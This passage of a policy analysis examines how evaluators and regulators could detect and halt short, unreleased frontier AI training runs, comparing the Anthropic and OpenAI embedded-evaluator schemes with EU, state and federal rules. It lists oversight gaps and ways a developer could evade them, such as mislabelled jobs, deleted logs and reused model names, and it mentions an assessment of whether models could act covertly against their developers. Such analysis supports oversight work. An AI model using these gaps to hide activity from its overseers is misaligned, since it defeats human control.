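The evaluator first has to learn that the run exists. A cluster's job queue, the software that assigns chips to waiting jobs, shows who asked for how many chips. An evaluator who doesn't look until 9 a.m. on Monday finds the run more than half finished, with $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations done. It will pass $10^{25}$, the lower of the two legal thresholds, at about half past three that afternoon. An automatic message whenever somebody requests a large block of chips would let the evaluator start work during the weekend, provided someone is on call to read it. A week has 168 hours, so keeping someone on duty at all times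 takes at least five people.

The evaluator should check the queue against the chips' logs or an electricity meter, in case a team hides the run under another job's name. This check may be harder at some companies, because developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal computing, as METR found in a separate assessment.

The evaluator can then ask for the run's risk assessment. If it is missing, or describes a smaller run or an earlier model, the evaluator knows within hours that something is wrong. If it is complete, the evaluator can ask the person in charge how the plan differs from the last run and which results would make the team stop.

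While the run continues, the evaluator can test each day's checkpoint, read a sample of the model's attempts and check whether anyone reviews the monitors' alerts. Evaluators need to write these tests beforehand, because if they spend the first week writing them, the run will end before they finish.

Under GovAI's reporting route, an evaluator who finds a serious problem on Tuesday would tell a senior safety employee and then the board. The employee could pause the run that day. Keeping the chips idle for 24 hours would cost about $4.8 million, and the team could resume from the latest checkpoint. But if the employee refuses and the board takes a week to meet, the run will have finished before the board discusses it. For short runs, the agreement should therefore require a pause after a serious alarm until somebody with authority has responded.

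### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the internal risk team. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the team's reports, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as the first partner. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic added that many details were still being worked out and that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

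OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four organisations, each with a defined task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what they will do:

- Apollo Research will examine selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, flagged behaviour and records of OpenAI's interventions. It will judge whether the models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
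- Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish what it finds.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

These arrangements are temporary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Apollo has a team of six for four months and will produce two reports, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

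The restrictions on talking to staff support that criticism. Under terms that Apollo published, if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The lack of chat access matters for short runs because an employee's casual message may be the first sign of an undeclared run.

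The table applies these commitments to the five-day run.

| Step | Anthropic's pledge | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| See the run in the job queue | Probably, if access matches the risk team's | Uncertain; the resources OpenAI lists don't include the queue |
| Ask for its risk assessment | Probably | If the agreed assessment needs it |
| Watch the run | Yes, in principle | Yes, for runs within an assessor's task |
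| Raise an alarm | Yes, but the reporting rules were unsettled in September | Yes, with a protocol for disputes |
| Stop the run | No announced power | No announced power |

Anthropic's pledge goes further on paper, while OpenAI has published more about who will do what. An ordinary five-day run at OpenAI could still fall outside all four tasks, particularly if it isn't part of the largest reinforcement learning run.

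Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the only frontier developers that had named embedded evaluators by early December 2026. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed support for the idea. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed September's White House accord, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but a company could keep that promise with an annual visit from one.

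### Independence, staffing and authority

Accenture's position shows how an evaluator can come to depend on the developer it evaluates. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture is also training 30,000 people to use Claude under a deal between the two companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. This deal seems to breach the open letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its need for access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with the companies' employees.

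Charnock and colleagues suggest several safeguards. Evaluators could rotate between companies, disclose their conflicts of interest, and have colleagues who aren't embedded review their findings. They could also wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed, as some senior US bank examiners must for a year. These measures should help against familiarity and the hope of a job, but a host could still end the arrangement or cut it short, whereas a nuclear plant can't shorten a resident inspector's stay. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release and received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The standard SecureBio follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

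Qualified evaluators are also scarce. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and many people with the right skills have worked with AI developers or know people who do. But placing a team as large as the Federal Reserve's at each of five frontier developers would take only 75 to 100 people. Hiring that many looks achievable over a few years with the money Anthropic and Accenture have promised, though training consultants to recognise a dangerous training run may take longer than hiring them. Until enough evaluators are trained, those available could cover the largest runs continuously and sample the rest.

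Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Company laptops, logs of what evaluators open and a ban on taking copies away can protect training data, which is mainly valuable in bulk, but not an idea that fits in a sentence, such as a new training method. Apollo relies on confidentiality agreements to protect such ideas. Charnock and colleagues add a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor, and argue that with strict enough terms, evaluators could pose less risk than employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival. The argument is persuasive for a small team, but each additional evaluator is another person who could leak.

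An evaluator with full access may still be unable to stop anything. Publication puts some pressure on the developer, but a quarterly report could appear three months after a five-day run ends. The developer may also control what the report contains. In METR and Redwood's investigation of the July attack, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

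In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for government supervisors who can gather information and act on it. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training above a compute threshold, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could then require changes, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills acknowledges that officials could use these broad powers arbitrarily or become too deferential to the industry. A narrower power to pause a run for a few days, with a quick appeal, would limit the danger of arbitrary use and be enough for a five-day run.

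A developer can also decline to host evaluators. Charnock and colleagues warn that a voluntary scheme exposes participating companies to legal and reputational risks that other companies avoid. They suggest that credible scrutiny may improve a company's reputation, which could persuade a developer with cautious customers to take part. A developer that wants to keep a run secret has much less reason to do so, and even a company with evaluators at its main site could move such a run to a cluster they don't know about.

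## What AI laws and bills require between audits

Few AI laws require developers to host outside evaluators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus for the milder requirement that frontier developers write and publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company assesses and limits the risks of its models. A framework applies between audits, but it doesn't give officials a list of training runs. As of early December 2026, no US law in force requires a developer to report a training run, before or after it happens. The closest rule is the EU's requirement to notify officials of large models.

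The table compares the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, as introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026. New York's RAISE Act shares California's column because it largely follows California's law.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; Commission can enforce the rules on large models since 2 August 2026 | California: in force since January 2026. New York: from January 2027 | Bill |
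| Trigger | More than $10^{25}$ operations in total | More than $10^{26}$ in total; most duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | More than $10^{26}$ in total; most duties also need high revenue and spending |
| Notice of a run | Within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of knowing that the model will | None | None; the company registers once a year |
| Records and retention | Technical documentation, including operations and training time; ten years under a voluntary code | Full versions of documents published with redactions, five years | Audit and assessment reports; supporting material for assessments, five years |
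| Outside audit | No fixed interval | None required | Every year; for the largest developers, also a report at least every six months |
| Access without warning | On request only | None | On request; officials can order extra assessments at any time |
| Internal use | Partly covered | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same summaries, plus outside assessment at the largest developers |

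### The EU's two-week notice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has this risk once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ operations in total. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

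The start date of the two-week notice period matters a lot for short runs. A run of just over $10^{25}$ operations takes 2.9 days on the 100,000-chip cluster used in earlier examples. If the period starts when the model passes the threshold, the notice can arrive two weeks after training has ended. If it starts when the developer books the chips, perhaps a month ahead, the Commission learns of the run at least two weeks before training begins. The Act's preamble supports the earlier date, noting that developers allocate computing in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. But the Act has no hold point, so the developer can start training without waiting for a reply.

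Developers must also keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission on request. Annex XI of the Act lists the contents, which include the number of operations, the training time and the energy used. An official can check these figures against one another. For example, a developer that reports $10^{26}$ operations in ten days would have needed about 290,000 chips of the kind in the earlier examples. The documentation describes the model, though, and the Act doesn't require developers to log every run or keep their checkpoints.

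Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model through an interface or its source code, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The articles on general-purpose models provide for requests but don't mention unannounced visits.

The biggest gap is internal use. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and its preamble exempts a developer's own model from these duties if its use is purely internal, isn't essential for a product or service that others receive, and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that only helps researchers design the next model might qualify. The Commission could argue that such research is essential to the company's future products, but a developer would have a reasonable case for not reporting the model.

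The Act's most useful rule for short-lived deployments is in a different part, which covers "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. Once the high-risk rules take effect, providers and users of these systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum covers the time between quarterly inspections but not annual ones. A general research agent like those in the Hugging Face attack would usually not count as high-risk.

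### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward its threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. This closes one gap in a threshold for single runs, since a developer can't avoid the law by stopping pretraining just below the threshold and continuing under another name. The law also covers a developer who has started training and intends to pass the threshold.

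California requires a large developer to publish its framework and, when it releases a new model, a transparency report, but it does not require notice of individual training runs or deployments. A model that stays inside the company does not need a transparency report. For internal models, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing.

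The summary covers assessments, so it needn't give the dates, size or number of training runs. If the company hasn't assessed a new model, the summary may not cover that model at all. The framework should limit this problem, since it must describe how the company reviews risks before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". But the company has some freedom to decide what counts as extensive.

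California's law also protects certain safety staff who tell the state's attorney general about serious dangers. An employee may be a better source on an undeclared run than any document the law requires, and could report it while the run is still going.

The state passed two more laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern AI auditors and certifiers. In the versions debated in 2025, SB 813 had the state designate private bodies to certify developers that volunteered, and AB 1405 required AI auditors to join a public register. Such rules might improve audits, but neither version required developers to be audited or to report their runs.

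New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires large developers to file an ownership statement. Officials can use these statements to identify which companies to watch, but not to find out what those companies are training.

Illinois goes further on audits with SB 315, which requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of frontier AI rules. An annual audit can cover every run of the past year if the records still exist. But in a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. If the framework doesn't mention listing runs or storing checkpoints, the auditor has no standard to hold the company to on those points, a weakness SOC 2 reports share.

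### Voluntary promises and a reporting rule that lapsed

At the federal level, developers are mostly bound by promises. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that the White House's SI (super intelligence) Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire their external auditors.

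A deadline for hiring an auditor is easy to check, because the developer either has a contract or doesn't, but the auditor's work afterwards matters more. A useful contract would give the auditor a full list of runs and access to the job queue, and would require the developer to keep records for a minimum period. Without those terms, a developer could meet the deadline and still finish several large runs before the auditor's first visit.

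An executive order of 2 June 2026 also relies on consent. It directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing under this framework. Because access comes shortly before a developer shares a model outside the company, the framework would not give the government access to a model that is never shared.

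The federal government had a stronger reporting requirement for a while. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop large models. The reports had to cover current and planned training, and who held the model weights. The order set its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, but at only $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The lower threshold reflected the danger that a small specialised run can pose, and neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act has a similar one.

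The department's 2024 proposal would have required developers to file quarterly reports, but it lapsed when President Trump revoked the order. The reports would have given officials advance notice of any run a developer was already planning when it filed. If a developer planned and finished a ten-day run between two reports, officials would have learned of it only afterwards, but the developer would still have had to identify the run, which California's summaries don't require.

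### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines most of the ideas in the state laws and adds a power to stop work. It counts all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, as California does. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would run the scheme.

The duties depend on the combined size of a company and its affiliates over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must register every year, publish a framework, undergo an annual compliance audit and, every three months, send summaries of its assessments of internal use. It can send the summaries on a different schedule only if the under secretary agrees, whereas California lets the developer choose the schedule.

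A "very large" developer, defined as one that has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, must also retain a licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier assesses whether the developer's precautions are adequate, as well as whether it followed its own framework. It reports at least every six months and has access to unredacted records, staff and systems on request. Its assessments also cover internal use, and the under secretary can order an extra one at any time.

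These revenue tests are poorly suited to internal models. A company could spend billions of dollars training a powerful model for its own research, but with revenue of less than $50 million, it would not have to register, undergo an annual audit or provide summaries. SB 53's $500 million revenue test would also exempt it from the duties of large developers. A test that applied when either revenue or spending was high would cover such a company.

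The bill's retention rules also leave out most of what an inspector would need. The developer must keep audit reports for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years, and must keep assessment reports and their supporting material for five years. So the developer must keep a run's records if a verifier uses them, but if the verifier doesn't know about the run, the developer may delete its job logs, data list and checkpoints before the next report. On AWS, the default log of who created a machine would disappear after 90 days, about half the time between six-monthly reports.

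If new information during a run shows that a verifier's last favourable finding is no longer valid, the verifier has seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the under secretary. The developer then has seven days to say what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to give an opinion. A ten-day run could end before the developer has to answer.

The bill has a faster route for an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the verifier must refer to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, and the order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the risk is too urgent. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with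 renewal only on a new finding. Unless it says otherwise, an order also covers models that the developer makes by fine-tuning the suspended one, so a developer couldn't avoid it by continuing to train a copy under a new name.

The penalty for ignoring an emergency order is up to $10 million a day, and doing so can be a crime. Most other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, but the penalty for operating without registration is $10,000 a day. The 100,000-chip cluster uses $4.8 million of chip time a day, so the registration penalty would add about 0.2% to the cost of a run and would hardly deter a developer that wanted to remain unknown.

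The July text would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Her revised version drops this provision. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that an outline of 19 November would keep more protective state laws and replace only weaker ones. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of three serious frontier AI bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the original Republican sponsor, has not formally joined the revision.

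### SAFE, MONITOR and narrower bills

The other two bills in that comparison are a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would let a Commerce Department regulator block dangerous models. The bills differ in when the regulator would intervene.

MONITOR would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would be a strong check on products, but a developer that keeps a model for its own research would not need approval. The scheme would then depend on its independent verification organisations to notice the model.

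SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external use. This would move the hold point to the end of training, before a new model can help build its successor. Because the evaluators would be government staff, the company couldn't choose or dismiss them.

According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models improve or on the inputs they use to build them. Computing is one of the main inputs. To enforce a limit on it, CAISI would need to know how much each developer used, including on failed or secret runs. Without something like the notices, closing reports and meters described in earlier sections, it would have to rely on the companies' own totals.

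Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The July version of FRONTIER could be just as slow, because the government would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire one. Both bills would allow emergency orders sooner, but these would do little about a run that nobody has reported.

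Several narrower bills show how much depends on the definition of a covered model:

- The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model before its first release. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30 more, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Like MONITOR, the bill is tied to release.
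- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. It covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face fails both conditions, since it began during a test and involved an unreleased model, yet the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role.
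- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines on tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists it among bills that lawmakers had announced but not yet introduced in September. It comes closest to the problem of short-lived deployments, because it looks at individual agents instead of the model behind them.

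The Ban Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban the development of superintelligence, even if the developer kept the model internal. According to WLRN, their summary defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans. To stop a forbidden training run rather than punish it afterwards, regulators would still need a compute threshold or tests of checkpoints.

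None of these bills is close to becoming law. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but President Trump will still have a veto. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A ten-day run that nobody releases

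One example shows how these instruments differ. A large US developer has an internal model trained with $7 \times 10^{25}$ operations. On 4 January 2027, it starts ten days of reinforcement learning on 100,000 chips. The run adds about $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations and costs $48 million in chip time. The model's total passes $10^{26}$ on the ninth day, 12 January, and the run ends on 13 January. Researchers then use the model to design its successor, and the company never releases it. No reportable safety incident occurs.

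The run alone is about a third of the American threshold, but it counts because SB 53, the RAISE Act and FRONTIER add it to the earlier training. The table assumes the developer is big enough for every duty to apply, it sent its last summaries on 3 January, and the bills and the Illinois audits are already in full effect. For FRONTIER, it also assumes the verifier's last report is dated 3 January.

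| Instrument | Who learns of the run | When | From what record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably nobody outside; the Commission if the internal use counts as essential to a product | When the Commission asks | Technical documentation |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Perhaps state officials | By 3 April, 80 days after the run | A risk summary that needn't mention the run |
| Illinois SB 315 | Perhaps the auditor | At the next annual audit | Whatever the developer has kept |
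| White House Accord | Perhaps the hired auditor | No set date | Whatever the contract provides |
| 2024 reporting proposal (lapsed) | Commerce Department | Before the run if the developer planned it early enough, otherwise in the next quarterly report | A report on the run itself |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Perhaps the under secretary; probably the verifier | By 3 April for the summary and 3 July for the verifier's report, unless the verifier notices earlier | Risk summary; the developer's systems and records |
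| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Before the first internal use | Their own tests |
| MONITOR Act | Perhaps a verification organisation | No licence application, so no fixed date | The developer's records |

Under the laws that will be in force in January 2027, the developer could obey every rule without telling any official the run's dates or size. The parent model passed the EU threshold long before January, so if the developer had once planned to sell it, the Commission should already have a notice. Under the Commission's guidelines, later training by the same developer counts as part of the same model's life, so the new run would probably lead to updated documentation but no second notice.

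FRONTIER, read literally, might not allow an order until late in the run. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than $10^{26}$ operations, and this model doesn't pass that threshold until the afternoon of 12 January. If the verifier sees alarming results on 8 January and refers the case on 11 January, within its 72 hours, the secretary might have to wait another day for authority to issue an order. By then, only about 32 hours of training would remain. A court might read the bill more broadly, because its definition of a developer includes one who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. Applying the power to any run whose planned total exceeds the threshold would remove the doubt. An order after the run would still be useful, since it could stop the researchers from using the model.

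SAFE performs best in this case, but the table assumes that its evaluators know about every new model. A company could keep the old model's name after the ten days of training, and the evaluators might not realise there was a new model to test. To detect the change, they would need to compare a hash of the weights in use with the hash of the version they last approved.

FRONTIER could produce a better record of training runs without a new section. The July text lets the under secretary set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments by regulation. These could include a complete list of training runs since the last report, which the verifier would check against the cloud provider's bills or the cluster's own logs. The under secretary may also require additional information in the report that a developer files within 30 days of each assessment, and could ask for the same list there. Either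 list would arrive months too late to stop a ten-day run in January, but the developer would have to account for that specific run and keep the records until the verifier had checked them.
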